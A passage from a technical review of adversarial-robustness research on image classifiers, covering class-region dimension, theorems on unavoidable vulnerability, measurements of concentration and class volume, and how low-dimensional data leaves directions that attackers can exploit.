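$$\text{PR} = \frac{(256 + m)^2}{21.3 + m/6 + m^2/10}.$$

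| Average squared distance $m$ | PR of the final images | PR of the changes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,058 | 10 |
| 10 | 2,144 | 10 |
| 50 | 335 | 10 |
| 100 | 122 | 10 |
| 300 | 34 | 10 |

These imaginary networks would produce a strong correlation between distance and PR, even though the climbs have the same structure in all of them. One could avoid the problem by subtracting each starting image from its final image and computing the PR of the differences.

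Long climbs don't automatically lead to a low PR. Suppose that every climb adds more of one fixed pattern until the image reaches the same score. The final images then hardly vary along that pattern, but they keep the full variance of the static in the other 3,071 directions, so their PR is 3,071 however long the climbs are. The low PRs of robust networks therefore mean that the final images differ from one another mainly in a limited number of directions.

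The climbing procedure also differed between networks, because some of the more robust ones needed added noise or momentum. Momentum keeps an image moving in its earlier direction, which can carry it past the nearest point of the region and exaggerate the distance.

It is also unclear how the large distances relate to attacks. The usual budget allows a squared distance of at most 3. Two regions at squared distances of 100 and 600 are both far out of reach, so the difference between them can't explain why one network is more robust than another. The averages may include some much closer images, though, and an attack doesn't need 90% confidence in the wrong class. One could instead measure the distance from each photograph to the nearest image with a wrong label, but that distance is nearly the same as robustness, so the correlation would be close to true by definition.

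### Larger images and recognisable samples

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with 13 networks and nine classes. They used only networks that label at least 70% of unaltered images correctly, so that large differences in ordinary accuracy would not distort the comparison. As before, more robust networks have regions with a lower PR, and regions with a lower PR lie farther from static. The PR of the robust networks levels off as the number of samples grows, while the ordinary network's PR is still rising at a million samples.

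This makes it unlikely that the trend is specific to small images. But the repeat experiment uses the same kind of climb and again applies one threshold to all networks, so any bias from those choices would affect both sets of results.

On both datasets, samples from ordinary networks look like static. On CIFAR-10, a few samples from the most robust networks look like the right animal, and on ImageNet they show textures, patches of colour and parts of objects. Samples from robust networks also have more large-scale structure relative to fine detail, as photographs do, but they don't fully match photographs and have more contrast overall.

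Salvatore and colleagues call these cases "sparks of alignment" and connect them with regions whose dimension approaches that of photographs. But the recognisable dog in the table comes from a region with a PR of 307, which is still about thirty times the figure for photographs. Dimension may not be what makes these samples recognisable, since the longest climbs also change the image most and so have the most chance of producing something visible.

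A recognisable sample also doesn't mean the network sorts images the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They used an image generator and an evolutionary search to find 1,008 images on which two of the networks disagreed, for example where one network's label was "lion" and the other's was "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

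The four networks matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, which is close to chance. The average had to be about 50% because each person had to pick one of two labels, so every answer agreed with exactly one of the two networks being compared. It is more informative that no network stood out. Although their robust accuracies ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%, people did not agree more often with the more robust ones.

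Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. The networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So robust networks share some of the human category boundaries, but greater robustness doesn't reliably bring a network closer to people. In earlier work, Golan and colleagues had made images on which robust CIFAR-10 networks disagreed, without using an image generator, and these images were often unrecognisable.

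### One threshold for networks with different confidence

Robust networks typically assign 60 to 70% confidence to their correct answers, while ordinary networks often assign 85% or more. Salvatore and colleagues nevertheless required 90% confidence from every CIFAR-10 network.

To see how much this matters, suppose that only two classes compete for an image. If the leading class has confidence $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$. Multiplying the network's scores by a constant $T$ raises these odds to the power $T$ without changing any label. To turn a typical 65% into 85%, we need

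$$T = \frac{\ln(0.85/0.15)}{\ln(0.65/0.35)} \approx 2.8.$$

After this rescaling, an image passes the 90% threshold if its original confidence was at least about 69%. An image that originally got 90% confidence from the robust network would get about 99.8% after rescaling, so the same threshold is much stricter for robust networks.

A stricter threshold makes the region smaller and the climbs longer, which probably lowers the PR. The effect may be small in ordinary networks, whose confidence rises so steeply that reaching even 99.8% might take only a slightly longer climb. Confidence therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole drop from 3,060 to 250. A simple check would be to set each network's threshold at its own median confidence on correctly labelled photographs. On ImageNet, the researchers lowered the threshold to 80% for all networks, so the mismatch remained.

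### The opposite result from 2022

An earlier paper by Fort and colleagues found the opposite correlation. Two of its four authors, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, also wrote the 2026 paper, which doesn't cite the earlier one or discuss the conflict.

Fort and colleagues trained WideResNets, a common type of classifier, in 11 widths. They trained each width 15 times from different random starting weights. The networks with higher-dimensional class regions tended to do better both on images with Gaussian noise and on CIFAR-10-C, the collection with the 15 kinds of corruption.

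| | Fort and colleagues | Salvatore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | WideResNets of 11 widths | 18 networks from RobustBench |
| Training | Ordinary, with altered copies of the images | Mostly adversarial |
| Robustness | To random noise and common corruptions | To attacks within 8/255 |
| Estimator | Cutting planes through photographs | PR and 2NN of images climbed from static |
| Confidence required | 50% | 90% |
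| More robust networks have | Higher-dimensional regions | Lower-dimensional regions |

One obvious difference is the kind of robustness tested. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 per colour value, so its typical L2 length was 2.8. This is longer than the 1.74 that the usual attack allows, but random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so a network can withstand it and still fail under attack. But Fort and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because earlier studies had found that it helps predict adversarial robustness, so this difference alone doesn't resolve the conflict.

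Training probably matters more. None of the WideResNets had adversarial training, and ordinary networks usually have a robust accuracy near zero, so the 2022 trend likely describes differences among networks that all fail under attack. The PR could hardly have revealed these differences, since an ordinary network's PR is already almost the same as that of pure static. Both trends could hold if dimension rises as ordinary training improves a network but falls with adversarial training.

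The effect of extra data on the dimension of the class regions evidently depends on how the network trains, which fits this account. When Fort and colleagues increased the training set from 250 images to 50,000, the dimension rose, and it rose again when they added altered copies. In the 2026 study, however, the most robust networks have the lowest dimensions, even though some of them trained on millions of additional synthetic images.

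The choice of estimator is less likely to have reversed the result. A region's cutting-plane dimension falls when the region moves away from the photographs where the search begins, and adversarial training should move regions away. Cutting planes would then also give adversarially trained networks a lower dimension. Applying the method to the 18 networks would test this.

Differences in confidence could produce both trends. Larger networks and networks with more training are often more confident, which makes a 50% threshold easier to reach and raises the cutting-plane dimension. Adversarial training lowers confidence, which makes a 90% threshold harder to reach and lowers the PR.

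The same idea could explain a surprising result about ensembles, which combine several networks by averaging their probabilities. Fort and colleagues found that larger ensembles had lower-dimensional class regions, whereas every other method they tried for improving a network raised the dimension. Suppose a strange image gets 95% confidence for "truck" from one network and 5% from each of two others. The average is 35%, so the image falls outside the ensemble's region even though it is well inside the first network's. An ensemble is confident only where its members agree. Neither paper rescales the confidences to test this explanation.

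### Cause or by-product

Adversarial training directly optimizes a network to keep its label unchanged within the budget around each training photograph, so high robust accuracy is the intended result. The low dimension of the class regions could be a side effect of this training and contribute nothing to robustness.

The side effect would still be interesting. Adversarial training only uses images within a squared distance of 3 from a photograph, while climbs from static in the most robust networks cover hundreds, so the training changes the network's behaviour very far from the photographs. It may do this by making the network's scores vary more slowly across the whole cube. That would make climbs longer and attacks less effective, and the PR would fall as in the ten-direction example above.

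Comparing classes within one network would be a better test than comparing networks. The 18 networks differ in size, architecture and training data as well as in dimension, whereas the ten class regions of a single network share all of these. If dimension matters, attackers should find it easier to change a photograph's label to a class with a high-dimensional region. In the network at 43.21%, for example, they should succeed much more often when the target is "frog" than when it is "dog". Targeted attacks could test this, but the study did not use them. Its robust accuracies count any wrong label as a successful attack, so we can't tell from them which class regions are easiest to reach.

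### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data that help predict the label but that small perturbations can change. People can't make sense of these patterns, so a perturbation that alters them seems meaningless to us. On this view, a network fooled by an attack is using real information about the things it classifies, such as trucks and dogs.

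Under this explanation, reliance on fragile features would also produce high-dimensional regions. Suppose photographs of trucks contain slightly more of some faint texture, and a network relies on it. Adding the texture to almost any image, including static, then makes the network more confident in "truck". Everything else about the image can vary freely, so the region extends in nearly all 3,072 directions. It also lies close to most images, because adding a faint texture changes an image only slightly.

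If adversarial training stops the network from using such textures, it has to rely on features that take larger changes to create, such as the outline of an animal. Climbs then become longer, and the samples may vary mainly in the position and shape of a few large structures. This would lower the PR and make some samples recognisable, so we can't tell from the correlations which of the two explanations is right.

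Salvatore and colleagues disagree, arguing that fragile features alone wouldn't explain why robust networks' class regions are more compressed as a whole. The fixed-pattern example above gives this objection some support, because replacing one faint pattern with a stronger one would lengthen the climbs but leave the PR at 3,071. To explain the fall in dimension, one also has to assume that the robust features restrict how the final images vary. That assumption is plausible but needs its own evidence.

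If small perturbations work by adding information about trucks, a second network trained on the same photographs should often respond to them too. If they work only because one network's truck region happens to pass close to the original image, we have less reason to expect them to transfer. The metamer experiments by Feather and colleagues show that much of what a network accepts is specific to that network. But those images started from noise and matched a network's internal activity in detail, so they don't rule out that ordinary adversarial examples contain fragile features that networks share.

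### Changing the dimension directly

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains networks directly for lower-dimensional regions, or a replication of the 18-network result.

Adding a penalty for high dimension to ordinary training would be difficult. Estimating the PR takes thousands of climbs per class, each with many gradient steps, and the estimate would need updating as the network changed. The network could also reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. Lower confidence would lengthen the climbs without changing any label, and masked gradients would make the regions harder to find without moving them. Researchers would therefore have to match confidence levels and run attacks designed for the new network before drawing conclusions.

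Ensembles provide an indirect test because they lower the cutting-plane dimension without adversarial training. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, introduced an elaborate ensemble that combines information from a network's internal layers and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. The defence initially appeared to have 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

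Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) later showed, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. With attacks adapted to the defence, they reduced its robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

This result alone doesn't refute the dimension hypothesis, because robust accuracy doesn't measure the size or dimension of the defence's class regions. But it shows why a measured drop in dimension would need careful checking. If masked gradients can make standard attacks fail this badly, they can also disrupt the climbs used to sample a region.

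Another way to separate the explanations is to make networks more robust without adversarial training. Haldar et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, did this by training longer or using second-order optimization, which accounts for the curvature of the loss. They attribute much of the vulnerability to training that stops before the network has converged in directions leading away from the data.

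Their networks would make a good test case. Fort and colleagues found that the dimension of class regions rose towards the end of training. If longer training raised both dimension and robustness in the same network, the gain in robustness could not depend on lower dimension. The existing results don't establish this, because the ResNet that Fort and colleagues followed through training used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network. Haldar et al. found that batch normalization suppresses the gains from longer training. A test would have to measure the dimension of class regions in a network without it, before and after the extra training.

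Research outside image classification hasn't yet tested the hypothesis either. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2025) covers language models as well as image classifiers, but it studies the dimension of data inside a network's layers. It links low dimension in the early layers to adversarial examples that lie away from the data, and reports that training on such examples improves robustness. The dimension of a layer's data could be low while the dimension of all the inputs the network accepts is high, or the reverse.

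Salvatore and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar problem. They expect that, for any given next word, exponentially many meaningless passages would lead a model to predict it confidently, and they note that attackers can use such passages. They don't estimate a dimension for these sets of passages. Text is made of discrete symbols that can't change by a tiny amount, so applying the image estimators to passages would require a new notion of distance.

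## Proofs that every classifier is vulnerable in high dimension

In 2018, four papers proved that every classifier is vulnerable on certain kinds of high-dimensional data. If these proofs applied to photographs, no network design or training method could prevent adversarial examples, and the dimension of a network's class regions would hardly matter.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies points on two spheres. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) considers images made by a generator, a program that turns random numbers into pictures. Mahloujifar and colleagues covered every space with concentration of measure, and Shafahi and colleagues covered images in the cube. All four proofs rely on concentration of measure, but they make different assumptions about the data and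 define a successful attack differently.

### What counts as a successful attack

Suppose an attacker changes an image $x$ into $x'$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions of success:

- **Prediction change:** the classifier gives $x'$ a different label from the one it gave $x$.
- **Error region:** the classifier's label for $x'$ is wrong for $x'$ itself.
- **Corrupted instance:** the classifier's label for $x'$ differs from the correct label of $x$.

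For a correctly labelled photograph of a cat, the three definitions agree as long as the altered picture still shows a cat. They can disagree on artificial data, where a small change may alter the correct answer. One example is the task of sorting images of static by whether their average value is above or below 0.5. The boundary of a perfect classifier for this task is the brightness plane described earlier, which lies close to almost every image. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for nearly any image with a small perturbation, but can never cause an error, because the correct label changes too.

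| Proof | Data | A successful attack | Main condition on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over a sphere | Reaches an error | It makes some errors |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Reaches an error | Its error rate isn't extremely small |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Made by a smooth generator | Changes the prediction | No label covers more than half of the images |
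| Shafahi and colleagues | In the cube, with bounded density | Gives a label that is wrong for the original | The class region fills at most half of the cube |

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The task is to say which sphere a point comes from. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 solves the task perfectly, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool this rule.

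"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack then moved points along the inner sphere, so that their correct label never changed, and found errors at an average distance of only 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Dimension clearly mattered. In tests with 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack ended up finding no errors, while in 100 dimensions the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

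Their theorem relates this distance to the error rate. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The errors are farthest from everything else when they form a cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, and even a small cap extends most of the way there.

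In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.10. To double that distance, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate to about 1 in 600,000. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained, whatever their design, had errors about as far away as their error rates allowed.

The theorem does not apply if the classifier makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid around the centre. With 50 million training points, it learned a boundary that lies entirely between the spheres, so it had no adversarial examples on either sphere. With one million points, the boundary was wrong along more than 300 of its 500 axes, although 20 million random tests again found no errors.

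*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a modest amount of data is enough to build a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. A point's distances to labeled examples therefore show which sphere it is on, and a small perturbation barely changes those distances. Vulnerability on the spheres comes from high dimension combined with leftover errors, which a suitable method can remove.

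Real images may also allow errors to be much farther away than the spheres do. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They cut off the 1% of digits that lay farthest along a direction of high variance, and found that the average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits doesn't explain why the network's errors were so close.

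### Other spaces and generated images

Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the result from spheres to any concentrated space. They applied the earlier argument about small regions to the region where the classifier makes errors to show that most inputs lie close to an error.

Suppose the 3,072 values of an image are independent and uniform, and a classifier mislabels 1% of such images. A bound from Shafahi and colleagues implies that an attacker can get 99% of images mislabelled by changing at most 169 values (5.5%) in each. The number of values an attacker must change grows only with the square root of the dimension, so the share shrinks as images get larger. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images form a concentrated space.

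Fawzi and colleagues tried to get closer to natural images. They assume that a generator makes each image from $d$ independent normal random numbers, and that it is smooth, meaning that moving its input by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$ for some constant $L$. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share whose label changes within a distance $\eta$ is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

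At $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. The proof applies concentration of measure to the random numbers, and smoothness then ensures that a small change in these numbers makes only a small change in the image.

Fawzi and colleagues judge whether $2L$ is small by comparing it with the typical length of an image, which they scale to about $\sqrt{d}$. If $L$ is 1, a perturbation of $2L$ is 20% of an image's length when $d$ is 100 and 2% when $d$ is 10,000. The dimension $d$ is the number of inputs to the generator, which is closer to the data dimension than to the number of pixels.

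They also prove that different classifiers share adversarial examples. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of images, and no label covers more than 45%, then at least 73% of images have a perturbation of length $2L$ that changes both predictions. Geometry could therefore explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, without the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues propose.

However, the limit is very loose for real networks. With a generator with 100 inputs trained on CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a quarter of images change label under some perturbation no larger than 10% of their norm. Fawzi and colleagues measured distances of 0.2% for an adversarially trained network and about 0.02% for ordinary networks. The adversarially trained network could have been 50 times as robust without contradicting the theorem.

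The proof places no condition on how a classifier works, so it also applies to people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input. One alternative is a generator that uses a separate function for each class, since a tiny change in its input could then switch the image from a cat to a truck with no intermediate images.

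### The bound for images in the cube

The theorem by Shafahi and colleagues needs no generator. They assume that the images of a class $c$ have a probability density on the cube that never exceeds some number $U_c$. If the images are spread evenly over the whole cube, $U_c$ is 1. The argument has four steps:

1. The classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class $c$, so the inputs it assigns to other classes fill at least half.
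2. By the inequality given earlier, expanding that other part by a distance $r$ covers all but a share $1 - \Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,r)$ of the cube.
3. An image of class $c$ is safe only if it lies in what is left. Otherwise the classifier mislabels it, or a change of length $r$ is enough to give it a wrong label.
4. The density is at most $U_c$, so at most $U_c$ times that leftover share of the class can be safe.

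In symbols,

$$\Pr(\text{misclassified or vulnerable}) \;\geq\; 1 - U_c\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,r\right)\right].$$

For evenly spread images, an L2 change of 1 puts at least 99.4% of the class in this group, whatever the input dimension. Divided equally among the colour values of a 224 × 224 image, a change of that length shifts each value by less than one of the 255 steps in an image file.

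A class spread over the whole cube would overlap with every other class, so no classifier could recognise it. A fairer assumption is that ten classes each fill their own tenth of the cube evenly and that the classifier is perfect. Then $U_c$ is 10, and a sharper version of the bound for small class regions still guarantees a successful attack for 99.9% of images. But this figure includes changes that really do move an image into another class, as in the brightness task. It also depends on the norm, and with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 the same calculation guarantees success for only 13% of images.

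### Are class densities bounded?

The theorem holds for any $U_c$, but it is useful only if $U_c is fairly small. At a distance of 1.74, the largest the CIFAR-10 budget allows, the bound drops to zero once $U_c$ reaches about 150,000. A class confined to a share $V$ of the cube must have a density of at least $1/V$ somewhere, so the bound is above zero only for classes that spread over more than about 1/150,000 of the cube.

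That is a huge share in 3,072 dimensions. A class that uses only half of the range of each colour value fills $2^{-3072}$ of the cube, or about $10^{-925}$. The bound then guarantees nothing for changes shorter than 26, which is more than the distance between two random images. Photographs are even more restricted because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss this problem. If photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface, they have no volume and their density is infinite. Adding random noise to each image gives them some volume, and Shafahi and colleagues suggest that their argument is still relevant to the noisy images. However, noise of up to 8/255 around one photograph fills only about $10^{-3694}$ of the cube. A whole class contains many photographs, but if they vary in about 20 dimensions, this raises the exponent by only a few dozen. The bound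 would still guarantee nothing at any distance much below 55, the length of the cube's longest diagonal.

They also show that extra pixels need not make images easier to attack. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the input dimension. They prove that the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier then doubles in length. The image also doubles in length, so the relative size of the perturbation stays the same. This happens because $U_c$ grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the higher dimension. They conclude that the data distribution, rather than dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

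### Localized classes and separation

As mentioned earlier, Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. To state this exactly, they place all inputs in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and call a class localized if all but a share $\delta$ of its images lie in a set $S$ with

$$\text{vol}(S) \leq C e^{-rn}$$

for some constant $C$. (They call such classes "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.) The theorem applies to any classifier that withstands L2 perturbations of length $r$ on all but a share $\delta$ of images.

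The proof makes the earlier argument about trimming a class region precise. Let $R$ be the region and $S$ the inputs that lie at least $r$ inside it. Expanding $S$ by $r$ can't take it outside $R$. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which limits how slowly volume can grow when a set expands, then gives

$$\text{vol}(S) \leq (1-r)^n\, \text{vol}(R) \leq e^{-rn}\, \text{vol}(R).$$

With $r = 0.1$ and $n = 3{,}072$, the safe inputs fill less than $10^{-140}$ of the class region.

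This condition is easier to meet than it looks. Pal and colleagues assume that images stay at least $r$ away from the edge of the ball, so that no perturbation can move an image outside it. All images then lie in a ball of radius $1-r$, which has $(1-r)^n$ of the full ball's volume. So every class is localized at this rate whether or not a robust classifier exists. A robust classifier only lowers the constant $C$ from the volume of the ball to the volume of a class region, so finding that photographs are localized is weak evidence that robust classification is possible.

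Separation between the classes matters more than the volume they occupy. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a share $\delta$ of its images, and at most a share $\gamma$ of its images lie within $2r$ of another class's set. Pal and colleagues prove that some classifier then fails on at most $\delta + \gamma$ of images under attacks of size up to $r$. If the sets are more than $2r$ apart, one can give every point within $r$ of a set that set's label, because no point is within $r$ of two sets. This construction works whatever the volume of the sets.

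An example with two classes on a unit sphere shows that a robust classifier can exist in high dimension. One class lies within 0.1 of a pole, measured along the surface, and its density is unbounded at the pole. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from the pole. A boundary 0.8 from the pole therefore classifies almost every point of both classes correctly, even after the point moves by up to 0.7. The bound by Shafahi and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the first class has an unbounded density and the second class's region fills more than half of the sphere.

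The best evidence that classes of photographs are well separated is the wide gap that Yang and colleagues found between the classes of CIFAR-10. But they measured only the images in the dataset, and photographs from different classes outside it could lie closer together.

### Measuring the volume of image classes

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much volume real image classes occupy. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures sorted by the program that made them (ResynthDB), and shrank each collection to several sizes. For each class, they found the perpendicular directions in which its images vary and built the smallest box along those directions that contains all of them. They then computed the decay rate

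$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \text{vol}(\text{box})}{n},$$

where $n$ is the input dimension. The typical side of the box, as a geometric mean, is $e^{-\lambda}$. The table gives $\lambda$ averaged over the classes.

| Collection | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

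For VegSeed, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05, and the volume falls from about $10^{-1067}$ to about $10^{-35{,}000}$. If the sides were constant, $\lambda$ would be the same at every resolution. Because they shrink, the volume falls faster than exponentially in the dimension.

If a class lies inside such a box, its density must be at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put this into the corrected bound by Shafahi and colleagues and wrote the perturbation as a mean squared error $\gamma$ per value:

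$$\Pr(\text{misclassified or vulnerable}) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}\; e^{-n(\pi\gamma - \lambda)}.$$

The bound is useful only if $\pi\gamma$ is at least about as large as $\lambda$. For VegSeed at 32 × 32, this requires a mean squared error of about 0.25, which is more than the 0.167 between two images of pure noise. At 96 × 96 it requires about 0.93, close to the error from turning every black value white and every white value black. The attacks in the same study typically needed a mean squared error between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. At those sizes the right-hand side of the bound is far below zero, so the theorem gives no information about these attacks.

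The volume estimates have serious weaknesses. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, which can vary in at most 299 independent directions, so a box around them would have no volume. To avoid this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. The box has 27,648 directions at 96 × 96 resolution, and its width in nearly all of them therefore comes from these alterations. They describe the copies as a numerical device and don't claim that the copies represent the true class.

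At 96 × 96, there are also barely more copies than dimensions, which makes the narrowest sides of the box too short. For independent, normally distributed data, a standard result about random matrices implies that this raises $\lambda$ by about 0.4 at 96 × 96, compared with about 0.03 at 32 × 32. Altered copies of the same photographs aren't independent, so the real error could be larger. Some of the growth in $\lambda$ is therefore probably an artefact. The box's large empty corners have the opposite effect, since the images may occupy much less volume than the box.

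None of this makes the bound useful. For a mean squared error of 0.001, which corresponds to the usual CIFAR-10 budget, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.003 or less, and the smallest average in the table is more than 250 times as large. The exact decay rates are not very reliable, but image classes still seem far too dense for the theorem to apply.

Robust classifiers may not exist even when the bound is empty, since the boxes of different classes might overlap. The researchers also found that each collection as a whole was localized, with a $\lambda$ of 0.43 for VegSeed at 32 × 32 and 2.31 at 96 × 96. Much of the localization is therefore common to all images in a collection and may do little to separate the classes.

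### Measuring concentration on real images

Volume is an indirect test, because what matters is how quickly a set of errors takes in more real images as it expands. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured this directly in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They looked for a region that contains a given share of images, as a classifier's errors would, but takes in as few others as possible when expanded by the attack budget. For L-infinity attacks, they covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then counted the test images in this region before and after expanding it.

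One region found in CIFAR-10 contained 5.94% of test images, and 18.13% when expanded by 8/255. The table below compares other regions with robust networks that have similar error rates.

| Images and budget | Region found | After expansion | Network's errors | Network's errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
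| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |

In the second row, the network's error under attack is close to the size of the expanded region the researchers found, so concentration could account for most of the network's vulnerability there, but not in the other two rows. On CIFAR-10, the attack added about 40 percentage points to the network's errors, while expanding the region added only 15 to its size. A better search might find regions that grow less, so the figures for the regions are upper limits on the vulnerability that concentration makes unavoidable for a classifier with that error rate.

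Nobody has built a classifier whose errors form such a region, and it may be impossible to learn one from a realistic number of examples, but networks have come closer since 2019. The CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 mislabels 6.32% of unaltered test images and at least 26.29% under attack. That increase is much closer to the comparison increase, from 5.94% to 18.13%, than the older network's increase was to its own comparison.

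That progress is also the clearest reason to doubt that the input space explains why ordinary networks are fragile. Ordinary and defended networks classify the same photographs, with the same 3,072 dimensions and the same perturbation budget, but only the defended ones withstand many of the attacks. Any limit that holds for every classifier must be loose enough to allow the robustness that defended networks achieve. The 2018 proofs rule out robustness for data spread much more evenly than photographs, but they can't explain why ordinary training produces a network that fails on photographs a defended network classifies correctly under attack.

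## Low-dimensional data in a high-dimensional input space

One group of explanations attributes the fragility of ordinary networks to what training leaves undetermined. CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in perhaps 20 or 30 directions. Training examples fix the network's outputs along those directions but carry almost no information about the other 3,040 or so, which an attacker can use. On this view, the important number is the codimension of the data, the input dimension minus the data dimension.

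### A boundary tilted towards unused directions

A linear classifier shows the mechanism. Suppose all images lie on a line in $D$ dimensions, so that only the first value $t$ varies and the other $D-1$ values are always 0. Cats have $t \geq 1$ and trucks have $t \leq -1$. The classifier computes the score

$$s = t + u \cdot z,$$

where $z$ holds the $D-1$ unused values and $u$ holds their weights, and it answers "cat" if $s$ is positive. On real images $z$ is 0, so every choice of $u$ gives perfect accuracy.

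Gradient training doesn't correct $u$ either. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the input value it multiplies, which is always 0 for the unused values, so these weights keep the random numbers they started with. (A penalty on large weights would slowly shrink them.) The boundary passes between the classes but tilts towards the unused directions, and its L2 distance from a cat at $t = 1$ is

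$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \|u\|^2}}.$$

If the attacker may instead change every value by a fixed amount, the change needed is 1 divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table gives both figures for $D = 3{,}072$, calculated without the limits on colour values.

| Size of each unused weight | L2 distance to the boundary | Change per value, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 |
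| 0.01 | 0.87 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.08 |

In the second row, each unused weight is only a hundredth of the useful one, yet an attacker can reach the boundary with almost exactly the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

Extra dimensions don't always bring the boundary closer in L2. If $u$ has length 1 regardless of how many values it covers, the L2 distance to the boundary stays at 0.71. The change per value still falls, from 4.5 steps in 3,072 dimensions to 0.7 steps in 150,528, because the attacker can spread the same total movement over more values.

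*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and colleagues, 2021) proposes a curved version, for neural networks, of the linear case that, according to the paper, Tanay and Griffin analysed in 2016. In this model, the decision boundary settles along the data early in training, then forms shallow dimples that put each cluster of images on the correct side. Every image ends up close to the boundary, in a direction in which photographs do not vary.

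### Covering the neighbourhood of the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculated how much training data a classifier would need to be robust. They model each class as a $k$-dimensional surface $M$. To withstand every perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$, a classifier must be right at every point within $\epsilon$ of $M$. These points form a region with all $D$ dimensions of the input space, even though $M$ has only $k$.

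Adversarial training teaches the classifier the correct label only in balls of radius $\epsilon$ around $N$ training images. Comparing volumes gives an upper limit on the share of the expansion that those balls can cover:

$$\text{share covered} \;\leq\; N\, \frac{V_D}{V_{D-k}}\, \frac{\epsilon^k}{\text{vol}(M)} \;\approx\; N \left(\frac{2\pi}{D-k}\right)^{k/2} \frac{\epsilon^k}{\text{vol}(M)},$$

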